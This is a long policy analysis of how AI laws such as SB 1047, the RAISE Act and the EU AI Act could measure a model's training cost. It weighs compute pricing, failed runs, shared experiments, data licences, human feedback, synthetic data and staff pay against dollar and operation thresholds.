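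Computing credits should count toward the cost of training, because a model trained with them is just as capable as one whose developer paid in full. A fair objection is that a university laboratory with donated computing may have very little cash for lawyers and auditors, but an exemption for universities would address that more directly. Discounts should not reduce the reported cost either, because the developer with the most bargaining power would then report the lowest cost.

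When a supplier is also an investor, its invoice can be almost useless as a measure of cost. Microsoft sells computing to OpenAI, and Amazon and Google sell it to Anthropic, and each has invested in its customer. Suppose a cloud company supplies 70 million chip-hours to a developer in which it holds shares. At $3 an hour, the bill is $210 million. If the cloud company charged $1 an hour and took extra shares to make up the difference, the bill would fall to $70 million. An auditor who wanted the true price would have to value the extra shares.

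Tax authorities have the same difficulty when two branches of one company trade with each other. They ask what independent companies would have charged, and a market-price rule does much the same for computing. The rule also works for longer chains of contracts. SemiAnalysis describes large cloud companies that rent capacity from smaller ones and resell it to an AI laboratory, keeping part of the revenue. There are then two invoices for the same hour of computing, but the market price doesn't depend on either.

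Custom chips are harder to value because some have no market price. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs. It rents some to cloud customers but doesn't sell them. To apply the ownership method to Google's models, Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what a TPU was worth. For the fourth generation, they put the manufacturing cost at about $2,200 and the price of an equally fast Nvidia chip at about $12,100, then used the geometric mean, about $5,200. They consider their ownership estimates for models trained on TPUs accurate only to within a factor of five, which is far too imprecise for a legal threshold.

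For TPUs that Google rents out, a rental rule can use the posted price, though Google sets it. For a chip that a company makes only for its own use, a regulator could use the price of a similar chip and adjust for speed. If the custom chip is half as fast as an H100, an hour on it would count as half an H100-hour. Neither SB 1047 nor the RAISE Act provided for this, so the developer would have had to choose the comparison, and a favourable choice could have made a large difference to the calculated cost.

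Prices can also change during a run. A developer that began a run of 50 million chip-hours in October 2025 would have calculated a cost of $85 million at the one-year contract price. By March 2026, the same hours would have cost $117.5 million. Both laws fixed the price at the start of training, so the run would have stayed below the threshold. Pricing each month's hours at that month's rate would be more accurate, but the developer would not know in advance whether the law applied to it.

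### When a law requires both numbers

When a law covers a model only if its training exceeds both 10^26 operations and $100 million, the hourly price of computing determines which condition matters. A 16-bit run of 10^26 operations on H100s at 40% utilisation costs $100 million at $1.42 per GPU-hour. At any higher price, the dollar condition has no effect, because every such run that passes 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million. All the H100 prices quoted above for 2025 and 2026 are higher than $1.42, so at those prices the dollar condition, which critics of SB 1047 saw as a serious weakening, would not have changed whether such a run was covered.

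For an 8-bit run, the two conditions coincide at a price of $2.85. At the one-year contract price, $100 million would have bought about 1.7 × 10^26 operations in October 2025 and 1.2 × 10^26 by March 2026. At the advertised median price in October 2026, it would have bought fewer than 10^26, so the operations count alone would have decided whether the law applied. Rising prices would have widened the reach of such a law considerably within a year, without a legislative vote.

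Over a longer period, better chips have the opposite effect. At the rate of improvement that Cottier and colleagues assume, a dollar buys about 38% more operations each year, so after three years $100 million buys 2.6 times as many. The dollar condition then determines whether the law covers a model.

If either condition were enough, as Casper and colleagues recommend, a chip shortage that raised prices would bring smaller models under the law. At $3.53 an hour, a 16-bit run reaches $100 million after only 4 × 10^25 operations. A legislature could prevent these shifts by writing a fixed price per operation into the statute. But that would turn $100 million into a fixed number of operations, so the law would no longer need the dollar figure.

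## Failed runs, experiments and the final training run

Even with an agreed price for a chip-hour, a regulator has to decide which chip-hours to count. Neither SB 1047 nor New York's original RAISE Act addressed a run that crashes halfway or a finished model that the developer never releases.

### Where the final run begins and ends

Some of the computing outside the final training run goes to failed runs, which crash or produce a model too poor to use. Some goes to discarded versions, which are working models or branches of a model's training that the developer drops in favour of others. Some goes to general research, which means experiments on methods that could help many models, such as a better way to mix training data.

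Epoch AI notes that people often call the experimental runs before a large training run "derisking runs". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, considers such experiments essential because a company wants to know its methods are right before committing the money.

In practice these categories overlap. During a long run a model's error sometimes jumps, and the engineers may go back to a copy saved before the jump and continue from there (a rollback). Suppose a run costs $1 million a day. After 60 days the engineers return to the copy from day 40, and they finish 50 days later. The company has paid for 110 days, but only 90 of them contributed to the released weights. The final run cost $110 million if the 20 abandoned days count as part of it and $90 million if they don't, so a law with a $100 million threshold would apply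 only in the first case.

A discarded version can also become part of a final run later. If a developer shelves a model in March and uses its weights in September as the starting point for another, the March run becomes part of that model's final run. Some developers train several branches in parallel and then merge them by combining their weights. Only the merged branches become part of the released model, although the developer trained the rejected ones for the same purpose. Erben and colleagues warn that the idea of a separate "training run" is getting vaguer as developers train in more stages and update models continuously.

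The boundary is least clear for general research. FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the central calculations in a language model, took about 6 × 10^20 operations to develop, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a study of the methods behind Llama 3 and another open model. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of 10^26, and the inventors published the method, so there would be little benefit in counting those operations toward every model that uses it. A company's unpublished research is harder to exclude, because it can use far more compute and benefits only that company's models.

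### How much goes to everything else

These borders matter because final runs can be a minority of a developer's computing bill, as Denain and Wu found at all three companies they studied.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
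| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The OpenAI total is the least certain of the three. It comes from press reports about documents shown to investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the rest of the year. According to Epoch AI, the reports put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years, which implies that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion and final runs' share of it would fall to 8%.

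Estimates for OpenAI's final runs are also uncertain. For GPT-4.5, the largest, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the low figures gives $130 million and multiplying the high ones gives $1.2 billion, though all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme. For Sora Turbo, a video model, the top of the range for the number of operations is 100 times the bottom.

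MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their own totals, so Denain and Wu only had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They matched each company's spending to the models it released about three months later, since developers pay for computing well before a release. They then converted operations into dollars with the formula from the previous section, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, chip prices and any missing operation counts. For reinforcement learning, their article gives a utilisation of 5–20% in one place and 1–10% in another. The lower range would make final runs more expensive and raise their share of the total.

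Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside computing suppliers, not the cost of hardware it owns, so the true share of its final runs is probably below 12.3%. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models and falls to 12.2% without them (90% range 6.4% to 23.5%). That figure is an underestimate, because Denain and Wu could not remove the research behind Hailuo from the total.

The exact percentages could easily be wrong, but the main finding is more reliable. Even if Hailuo 02 cost $51 million, the top of the estimated range, final training runs would still account for slightly less than half of MiniMax's R&D compute.

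The choice of definition makes little difference for the largest developers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and would exceed $100 million under almost any definition. The choice matters far more for MiniMax and Z.ai, which each spent roughly $30 million on final runs but well over $100 million on R&D compute.

### Whether discarded work counts

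In its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, would leave out discarded versions and branches because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". Erben and colleagues reach the same result with a more general test. They would count computation that directly updates the released model's weights or produces training material specific to that model's current state. A separate experiment does neither, so their test excludes it. They compare the lessons of such experiments to those of earlier work in the field, which also inform new models.

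Casper and colleagues, who would count all the technical costs of a project, criticise the Forum's rule as a loophole. For instance, a developer could train ten candidate models for $15 million each and release the best one. Under the Forum's rule, the model's cost would be $15 million, although the developer spent $150 million.

The best of ten attempts is usually better than a single attempt, and the developer paid for that improvement even though, as the Forum correctly notes, no weights pass from the nine rejected candidates into the released model. The developer also paid for an improvement when a failed run showed the engineers which settings to avoid, since the next run may succeed only because of it. Erben and colleagues' comparison with earlier work suits published research, which any developer can use, better than results that a company keeps to itself. They concede that any definition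 will encourage designs that satisfy its wording and evade its purpose.

Final runs may also be a worse guide to a model's abilities than they used to be. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5's, but that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included. A rule based on final runs would therefore treat GPT-5 as the smaller model. Epoch AI infers the total development compute indirectly, from the growth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. That spending also paid for work on other models.

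Counting experiments also has a drawback, because a model's cost then depends on whether another company built a similar one first. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can skip much of the exploration by learning from rumours, rivals' papers and the behaviour of their models. If the leader spends $90 million on experiments and $30 million on a final run, and a follower repeats the recipe for $35 million, the two models may be equally dangerous, but only the leader's costs more than $100 million. It is unclear how common this is. MiniMax's larger share for final runs is what one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai's share is not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

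The broad rule can also make a developer's total depend on bad luck. Two companies each complete a $60 million final run, but one of them had earlier lost $50 million on a run that faulty hardware ruined. Under the broad rule, that company's total is $110 million and the other's is $60 million. Their models could be identical, so the extra $50 million is not evidence of greater risk. The rule could even do some harm, because a developer that discovers a flaw after spending $60 million would have a reason to release the flawed model rather than start again and cross the threshold.

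Exempting every failure would be worse, because the developer holds all the records and would rarely admit that a failed run had taught it anything. A narrower exemption for time lost to hardware faults and power cuts looks workable, since logs made at the time would show them. The cost of bad experiments would still count, which would sometimes bring a wasteful company under the law, but a company that can lose $50 million and try again can probably afford the compliance work.

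Measuring the result would avoid the problem of luck. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories pace their work partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. Two models with the same loss would get the same score, however many runs had failed before them. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in reply and called loss an excellent research tool, but noted that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. It would therefore miss whatever a model gains at that stage.

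### The European Commission's answer

The European Union's AI Act measures training in operations rather than money. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations may pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) says that developers should, as a general rule, count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

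Most experiments and failed runs do not count towards a model's training compute. The Commission exempts compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Its examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training, and failed synthetic data experiments whose results the developer discards. If a large run fails and the engineers only learn to use different settings next time, its compute seems to be exempt. But if the developer reuses the run's weights, by merging them or starting another model from them, the compute counts.

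The Commission treats discarded data more strictly. When a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed the full set to find those 10. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that trains ten candidate models and keeps one. The developer would reply that people compared the candidates and took only knowledge from the nine they rejected. The guidelines don't mention this case, and either reading is defensible.

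The words "learnt by humans" may also become outdated. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly building the next version of themselves, and it includes a measure of how much of the company's research AI performs. If an AI agent runs an experiment, reads the result and changes the training recipe, no human has learnt the lesson. On a literal reading the exemption would not apply, so the same failed experiment would count or not depending on whether a human or an AI analysed it. The Commission presumably did not intend that, and it says the list of exemptions may change as technology evolves.

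Some smaller disputes may not matter in Europe, because the Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. In the rollback example, the abandoned 20 days add about 22% to the compute that produced the released weights. The developer must still document its assumptions, so an auditor could see how it treated those days.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

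DeepSeek-V3 is the standard example of how much a narrow count can leave out. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of $5.576 million for 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Pretraining took 96% of the hours. Most of the rest went on training the model to handle longer texts, and the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took only 5,000 hours, or $10,000. DeepSeek calculated the dollar figures from an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, much as a cloud-price rule would, rather than from actual payments.

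DeepSeek's reported hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculated from general formulas that a model of this design should need about 2.5 million hours. The calculation relies on DeepSeek's own description of the model, so it shows that the reported figures are consistent with one another but cannot prove them true. DeepSeek also reported that it never had to roll the run back, so there were no abandoned days of training to include or exclude.

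DeepSeek wrote in its report that the figure excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", but many people took it as the cost of creating the model. An ablation experiment removes or changes one ingredient to see what difference it makes. DeepSeek had also tested two of V3's main design features in an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2, which was both a product in its own right and, in effect, a trial run for V3.

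Casper and colleagues, who call the accounting "myopic", object mainly to a different omission, the cost of the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning through distillation. This is a fair warning to legislators, because the 5,000 hours after pretraining transferred abilities that had cost far more to create, but it is less fair as a criticism of DeepSeek, which described the distillation openly. Distillation also can't explain everything the model could do, since DeepSeek's own tests showed that the base model was already the strongest open one before that stage.

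Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what the full V3 project cost. If V3's final run took the same share of development compute as the final runs of the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the total would be between $25 million and $58 million. This is a rough guess, since those shares describe whole companies and DeepSeek may have worked differently. But it suggests that V3 might have stayed below $100 million even with its experiments included.

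### Dividing experiments among several models

A law that counts experiments and sets its threshold per model needs a rule for shared costs. Suppose a company spends $90 million on experiments that help three models, whose final runs cost $10 million, $20 million and $30 million. The largest model's total is $60 million if the cost of the experiments is split equally among the three models, and $120 million if all of it counts toward that model.

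| How to assign the $90 million | Model with $10 million run | Model with $20 million run | Model with $30 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $40 million | $50 million | $60 million |
| In proportion to final runs | $25 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| All to the largest model | $10 million | $20 million | $120 million |
| All to every model | $100 million | $110 million | $120 million |

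An accountant would naturally divide the $90 million in proportion to the cost of each final run, and no model's total would then exceed $100 million. But each total would depend on which other models the company has trained. If the smallest model comes out while the other two are only planned, it is assigned the whole $90 million and its total is $100 million. That total falls to $25 million once the company has trained the others. The company could also lower a model's total on purpose by training a fourth model. If the fourth model's final run cost $30 million, the largest model's total would fall from $75 million to $60 million without any change to the largest model.

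Charging everything to the largest model prevents this kind of dilution and is simple to apply, but it can be inaccurate if much of the research had nothing to do with that model. For example, a company whose largest run produces a language model would have to include its video experiments in that model's cost.

Charging the full amount to every model can be reasonable, even though the totals then add up to $330 million when the company spent $150 million. A threshold is supposed to measure what it took to create each model, so the totals don't have to match the company's spending. When a developer makes a chatbot and a coding assistant from the same base model, for example, the full cost of pretraining belongs to both, since neither would exist without it. The same reasoning applies to experiments that each model needed, but not to a large pool of research in which most experiments helped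 only one model or none.

The choice of rule could matter for a company like MiniMax. Denain and Wu's central estimate for Hailuo 02, $18 million, is slightly more than half of the company's final-run costs, so a proportional rule would assign the model about $80 million of the $141 million. At the top of their range, the model's share would be over $100 million. MiniMax would know its own costs better than outsiders do, but the result would still depend on which experiments the regulator included in the total.

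OpenAI spreads the cost of research compute over several years in its accounts, presumably because it expects later models to benefit from the research. A law could do the same, or it could count only experiments from a fixed period before the final run, such as 12 months. A fixed period is easier to audit, but a developer could finish its expensive experiments early and delay the final run until they no longer count.

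To handle such grey areas, Casper and colleagues would require developers to justify each estimate and exemption in an itemised report. An auditor could then at least see the pool of shared costs and the rule for dividing it. Large developers may already have some of the necessary records, since Anthropic now publishes a snapshot of how it allocates its compute. However, company-wide figures do not establish how much of an experiment should be counted towards each model.

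## Training data and paid human feedback

Training data may cost a developer nothing, or an amount that has little to do with how useful the data is. A developer can copy text from the web for free, license an archive, pay people to write or judge examples, or have a model generate them. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act counted only compute, so they left out any spending on the first three. Published cost estimates tend to leave it out too. Epoch AI's breakdown of the cost of developing GPT-4 and similar models divides the total among hardware, research staff and energy, with no share for data.

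### What developers pay for text

News publishers have signed some of the best-known licences. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that a three-year agreement between Meta and News Corp is worth up to $50 million a year. Meta had already signed seven agreements in December 2025 to use content from publishers including CNN, Fox News and USA Today in its Llama models. Another partner, the magazine company People Inc., describes its agreement as "all-you-can-eat". It reported $52.7 million in "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026, but that includes money from Apple News, so Meta's share is unknown.

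Few publishers are paid sums like these. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, calls News Corp's licence with OpenAI an exception that the rest of the industry mistakes for the norm.

The News Corp agreement could cost Meta $150 million over its full term. If a law counted licences toward a $100 million threshold, someone would have to decide how much of that fee to count toward each model. If Meta trained six models on the archive in three years, an equal split would add $25 million to the cost of each, while counting the full fee for every model would put all six over the threshold before any computing costs were included. Counting the full fee makes little sense here, because few models would be noticeably worse without one publisher's articles.

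Part of the fee may be for running a model rather than training it, because publishers also sell permission to look up their articles when a user asks a question. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 such deals, finds that training is becoming a smaller part of them. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) reports that Yahoo joined a collective licence in November 2026 that bases payments on how much an AI product uses an article in its answers and whether it credits the publisher. A flat fee has no separate price for training, so the developer would have to make up its own split, and a developer near the threshold would assign as much as it could to running the model.

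### What the free text would cost

Developers pay nothing for most of their training text. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write that text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. The estimates use the size of each model's training dataset and assume that a writer produces 30 words a minute for $3.85 an hour, a deliberately low wage. At that rate, writing the data would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

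At those rates, a thousand words cost $2.14 and a trillion words cost $2.1 billion. The method allows no time for research or editing, so it surely undervalues a textbook, though it may overvalue a forum comment written for fun. Kandpal and Raffel want developers to compensate writers, and their estimate doesn't need to be precise to support an argument about fairness.

The cost of paying people to write the training data would be useless as a legal measure of a model's size, because $100 million buys only 47 billion words at Kandpal and Raffel's rates. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give the example of a tiny model, with 600 million weights, trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 27 trillion words, which would cost $58 billion at the same rates if people had written all of it. The computing, 1.3 × 10^23 operations, would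 cost about $250,000 on H100s at $2.74 an hour. A developer could train a model a thousand times larger on the same text, and the data would have the same value.

A law can sensibly price donated or discounted chip time at the market rate. If it priced data the same way, the training cost of nearly every language model would exceed $100 million. A workable rule can therefore count only the money a developer actually pays for data, which depends as much on the developer's legal position as on the data it uses.

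*Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that, in August 2026, media executives said Anthropic believed its use of publishers' content was covered by fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. OpenAI, by contrast, had signed more than a dozen licences. Two developers could each spend $70 million on compute and train identical models on the same newspaper archive, one under a $40 million licence and the other relying on fair use. If licences count, the first model cost $110 million and the second $70 million, so a law with a threshold between those figures would cover only the developer that paid the newspaper.

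Some archives, such as a hospital's records or a company's private code, are not on the web, and a developer that buys access to them gets abilities its rivals can't copy for free. But a rule that counted only the cost of data not lawfully available for free would require a ruling on fair use before anyone could calculate a model's cost.

### What human feedback buys

The case for counting the cost of data is stronger when people make the data specifically for training. In the most familiar method, annotators see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict those choices. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the main model's attempts, so a limited number of human judgments can guide training across millions of attempts. Specialists such as doctors and programmers also write hard problems with solutions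 that a computer can check.

Some of this effort goes into practice environments, in which a model attempts a job and a program checks the result. One for bookkeeping might contain an invented company's accounts, a list of tasks and a test for each. When people build an environment, the cost is mostly wages. But Epoch AI notes that the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had other models generate whole environments, including the tools, tasks and scoring rules. In that case, the cost is mostly compute.

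Human-made data can cost far more than the training that uses it. ddkang's blog post *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that 600 high-quality annotations for one project cost about $60,000, or $100 each. That was about 167 times the cost of the training compute, which implies a compute cost of around $360. In a second case the ratio was about 30. A $360 run is too small to be a good guide to frontier models, but it shows that a compute-only figure can leave out most of the cost.

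Industry-wide figures are less reliable. The services firm AI Superior repeats an estimate that labelling companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn about three times the "marginal" compute cost of models including GPT-4o and Llama 3. It adds that the companies' revenue rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, which is hard to believe because Scale was already a large business in 2023. The comparison also sets revenue from all of these companies' customers against the compute for a handful of models, and appears to leave out experiments. Even if labelling did cost three times as much as final runs, Denain and Wu put final runs at roughly 10–23% of research and development compute, so labelling would cost about 30–70% as much as that compute, making it a major expense but not the largest.

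Erben and colleagues find that techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback can greatly improve specific abilities with comparatively little compute. This is the main reason to count the cost of annotation. A developer might pay chemists $40 million to write problems, then spend $2 million on compute to train one of its existing models on them. Counting only compute would put the cost at $2 million, even though the chemists' work made the model better at chemistry.

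An industry submission to the Commission, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, takes the opposite view and calls the amount of investment "even further removed" from a model's capabilities than compute or data. It also argues that data quality matters more than volume. The second point supports counting money, since skilled annotators charge more than unskilled ones. But equally skilled annotators charge very different rates in California and Kenya, and the model learns the same thing from either.

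### Whether an annotator's wage is a labour cost

An annotator's wage pays for labour that produces training data for the developer. Under a law that counts data and exempts labour, that wage has to be classified as one or the other. Early drafts of SB 1047 would have required this decision, because they capped fines at 10% of development cost, excluding labour. A developer that had paid a labelling company $10 million could have expected a dispute over whether the payment raised its maximum fine by $1 million.

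The table compares four ways to get 500,000 judgments about which of two answers is better. The assumed cost of a judgment is $20 from a paid person and 10 cents from a model.

| Who judges | Developer pays | Counted if only compute counts | Counted if data counts but staff pay doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | $10 million | $0 | $0 |
| A labelling company | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
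| Volunteers | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Another model | $50,000 | $50,000 or $0 | $50,000 |

The model learns much the same from all four if the judgments are equally good. Under the rule in the last column, a developer could cut its reported cost by $10 million just by hiring the labelling company's workers. (The compute-only column has two answers for a model's judgments because SB 1047 priced the computing power used to train a model, and producing labels is arguably not training.)

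A rule based on the task would count pay for time spent writing or judging training material, for employees and contractors alike. The rule on salaries would cover the rest of an employed researcher's pay. Developers would need time records, which labelling companies already keep. For researchers who occasionally correct a few answers, a law could ignore time below a set number of hours.

Volunteer feedback is harder to account for. Millions of people rate a popular chatbot's answers for free, while a startup without users has to buy similar ratings, so counting annotation as a training cost favours companies that already have an audience. A regulator could value volunteer ratings at what a contractor would charge. But users also leave conversations, corrections and complaints, and pricing those at market rates would soon bring the total back to the billions that Kandpal and Raffel estimated.

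### A $1.5 billion settlement

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers about $1.5 billion. According to Ehsan, this was roughly $3,000 a work, which implies about 500,000 books. The judge, William Alsup, had ruled that June that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not, so the remaining dispute was about how Anthropic obtained the books.

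Only $10 million of the payment corresponds to a data cost, because that is what Anthropic would have spent to buy the books at $20 a copy. Anthropic paid the other $1.49 billion because it pirated the books instead, and that money did not improve any model's abilities. Counting it would make the book costs of a model trained on pirated books look about 150 times as high as those of a model trained on the same books bought from a shop.

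It is also unclear which model's cost would rise. The infringement was in the library, and a library can serve every model a company trains. Dividing the settlement equally among ten models would add $150 million to each, enough to put all ten over a $100 million threshold. Timing is a further problem, because SB 1047 and the RAISE Act both fixed a model's cost at the start of training, when no developer could have known the size of a settlement years later. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, citing a status report from the authors' lawyers, gives 19 August 2026 for the first payment of $450 million and 25 September 2027 as the latest date for the second. Adding the settlement afterwards would bring a finished model under duties that were supposed to apply before training began.

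Exempting settlements but counting licences would reward, at least slightly, developers who take data first and pay later. The exemption would also be easy to exploit. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that the Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal. Such a payment can cover both past copying and future access, and the two sides can decide how much of it to call a settlement.

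A more consistent rule would exclude payments for permission to use existing text, whether under a licence or a settlement, and count payments for producing new data. It would include the $40 million for chemists but not the $40 million newspaper licence. The main drawback would be the omission of spending on private archives, since a developer could spend heavily on a hospital's records without adding to its reported cost.

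### Replacing people with models

Price is already a strong reason for developers to use synthetic data, and any rule that counts annotation as a training cost gives them another. At ddkang's figure of $100 each, a million problems solved by specialists cost $100 million and require no computing. A developer could instead have a model with 100 billion weights write ten solutions to each problem and keep the best.

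The guidelines from the European Commission give a common approximation for the operations needed to train a model:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Generating text needs about a third of that, or 2 operations per weight per token, because the model doesn't adjust its weights. If a solution takes 5,000 tokens, the ten million solutions take 50 billion tokens and 10^22 operations. Generating the solutions on H100s at 10% utilisation and $2.74 an hour costs about $77,000.

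The developer has cut a $100 million expense by more than 99.9%. The count of operations would barely change, since 10^22 is a thousandth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Even a law with separate thresholds for money and operations would not account for the swap. The swap works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, and people still have to write the problems or check the quality of generated ones.

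Generating text for pretraining takes a lot of compute because pretraining uses so much text. If a model writes all the training text for another model of the same size, and the developer uses each token once, generation takes a third as many operations as training. If the developer discards nine in ten of the generated tokens, generation takes more than three times as many operations as training. Epoch AI reports that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, most of it presumably with the stronger GPT-4o, took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example.

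### How the EU counts synthetic data

The AI Act's recitals include synthetic data generation in a model's training compute, so the European Commission's guidelines require developers to count it, including the compute for samples they discard. Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did not count synthetic data generation, and Epoch AI does not include it in its estimates of training compute.

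The requirement to count the compute used to generate training text can decide whether a model crosses the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 8 × 10^24 operations on text written by a model of the same size. If the developer discards none of that text, generating it adds about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, which brings the total to roughly 1.07 × 10^25 and puts the model over the threshold. If people had written the same text, the total would have stayed at 8 × 10^24, however much the developer paid them.

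The industry submission asked the Commission to drop the requirement. It argued that a whole synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in the final training data, and that isolating the compute used to generate the portion that does is technically infeasible. The Commission's rule on discarded samples partly answers this, because a developer that has to count everything it generated doesn't need to trace which samples it kept. The objection is more persuasive when several models share a dataset, or when the text comes from another company's model. A developer that buys such text may not know how large the model is, and would struggle to estimate the operations to within the 30% that the Commission allows.

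Developers do not have to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible. The European Commission exempts this data because nobody can reliably distinguish it from the rest of the public web. But on a literal reading, the developer in the example could publish its generated text before training on it and bring its total back down to 8 × 10^24. Publishing would also give the text to competitors, which is probably enough to deter developers from releasing valuable data but only a weak deterrent for bulk text. The guidelines do not specify whether a developer may exempt data that it published itself.

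A developer can also leave out the compute it used to train a reward model. The wages of the people whose judgments went into that model don't count either, because the EU threshold measures only operations. The exemption refers only to training, so if the developer then uses the reward model to score millions of attempts, the Commission's general rule on compute that improves a model seems to cover the scoring. Although human judging doesn't count, if the developer replaces the human judges with a model and keeps the model's judgments private, the compute for those judgments plausibly counts as synthetic data generation.

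## Researchers' salaries and shares

Cottier and colleagues estimated that research and development staff made up 29–49% of the full cost of developing OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. That estimate includes the shares that employees receive as part of their pay. Without the shares, staff made up 19–33%.

At the higher percentages, counting pay would mean that developers reached a $100 million threshold once their other costs came to $51–71 million. For example, the hardware used throughout GPT-4's development cost about $90 million. If staff made up 29% of the total, the bottom of the range, the full cost was at least $127 million.

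These estimates are rough, because Cottier and colleagues worked from the lists of contributors that developers published with their models. For three of the four models, they assumed a typical contributor spent 20% of a full-time job on the model. They put the cost of a full-time employee at $330,000 a year, with a range of $210,000 to $690,000. Most of that range is due to shares, which they valued at $35,000 to $490,000 a year, while base salaries varied from $140,000 to $160,000.

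The 49% figure for Gemini Ultra is probably too high. Google listed 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4, and many of Google's may have done very little. Google also trains on its own chips, which cost it less than Nvidia's, so pay makes up a larger share of the total.

### Pay in company accounts

More recent figures come from the accounts that MiniMax and Z.ai published for their stock market listings in January 2026. Epoch AI sorted the two companies' spending into categories, with shares included in staff costs.

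| Spending | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $142 million | $183 million |
| Staff | $48 million | $72 million |
| Running models for users | $38 million | $9 million |
| Other | $86 million | $48 million |
| Total | $314 million | $312 million |

Staff account for 25% of the combined cost of staff and R&D compute at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. Both figures are slightly below the range for the four older models, and they include employees who do no research. They are weak evidence about American companies because salaries in China and the United States differ so much.

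Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs in 2025 from its other non-compute expenses, and the two together came to $2.9 billion of the $9.7 billion total. Anthropic has since filed for a stock market listing, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of 26 October. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, just over half of operating costs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended filing extended the accounts to September. Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, puts compute and infrastructure costs for the nine months at $18.8 billion in its profile *Anthropic*. Revenue and the operating loss imply total operating costs of $34.5 billion, which leaves $15.7 billion for pay, marketing and every other expense.

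*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives figures that allow a closer estimate of the cost of shares. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Excluding share-based pay and charitable charges, it made an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%. The two results differ by $3.1 billion, of which $2 billion was for matching employees' donations, so share-based pay was probably about $1.1 billion. Spread over Anthropic's 5,300 employees, that is roughly $210,000 each in three months, or $840,000 a year. Even the top of Cottier and colleagues' range for shares, $490,000, now looks low for a company like this.

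### Whether pay measures anything useful

The best reason to count pay is that skilled staff can replace compute. In an earlier example, raising utilisation from 30% to 50% cut the cost of a run from $140 million to $84 million, below a $100 million legal threshold. If the developer did this by hiring 40 engineers at $500,000 each, counting their pay would bring the cost to $104 million, and the law would still apply.

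A figure that leaves out staff isn't the full cost of a model in any ordinary sense. Casper and colleagues exclude human labour without arguing for the exclusion, which seems inconsistent with their warning about exempt categories. Under their rule, an engineer's salary is exempt, but the price of software bought instead of having the engineer write it may not be.

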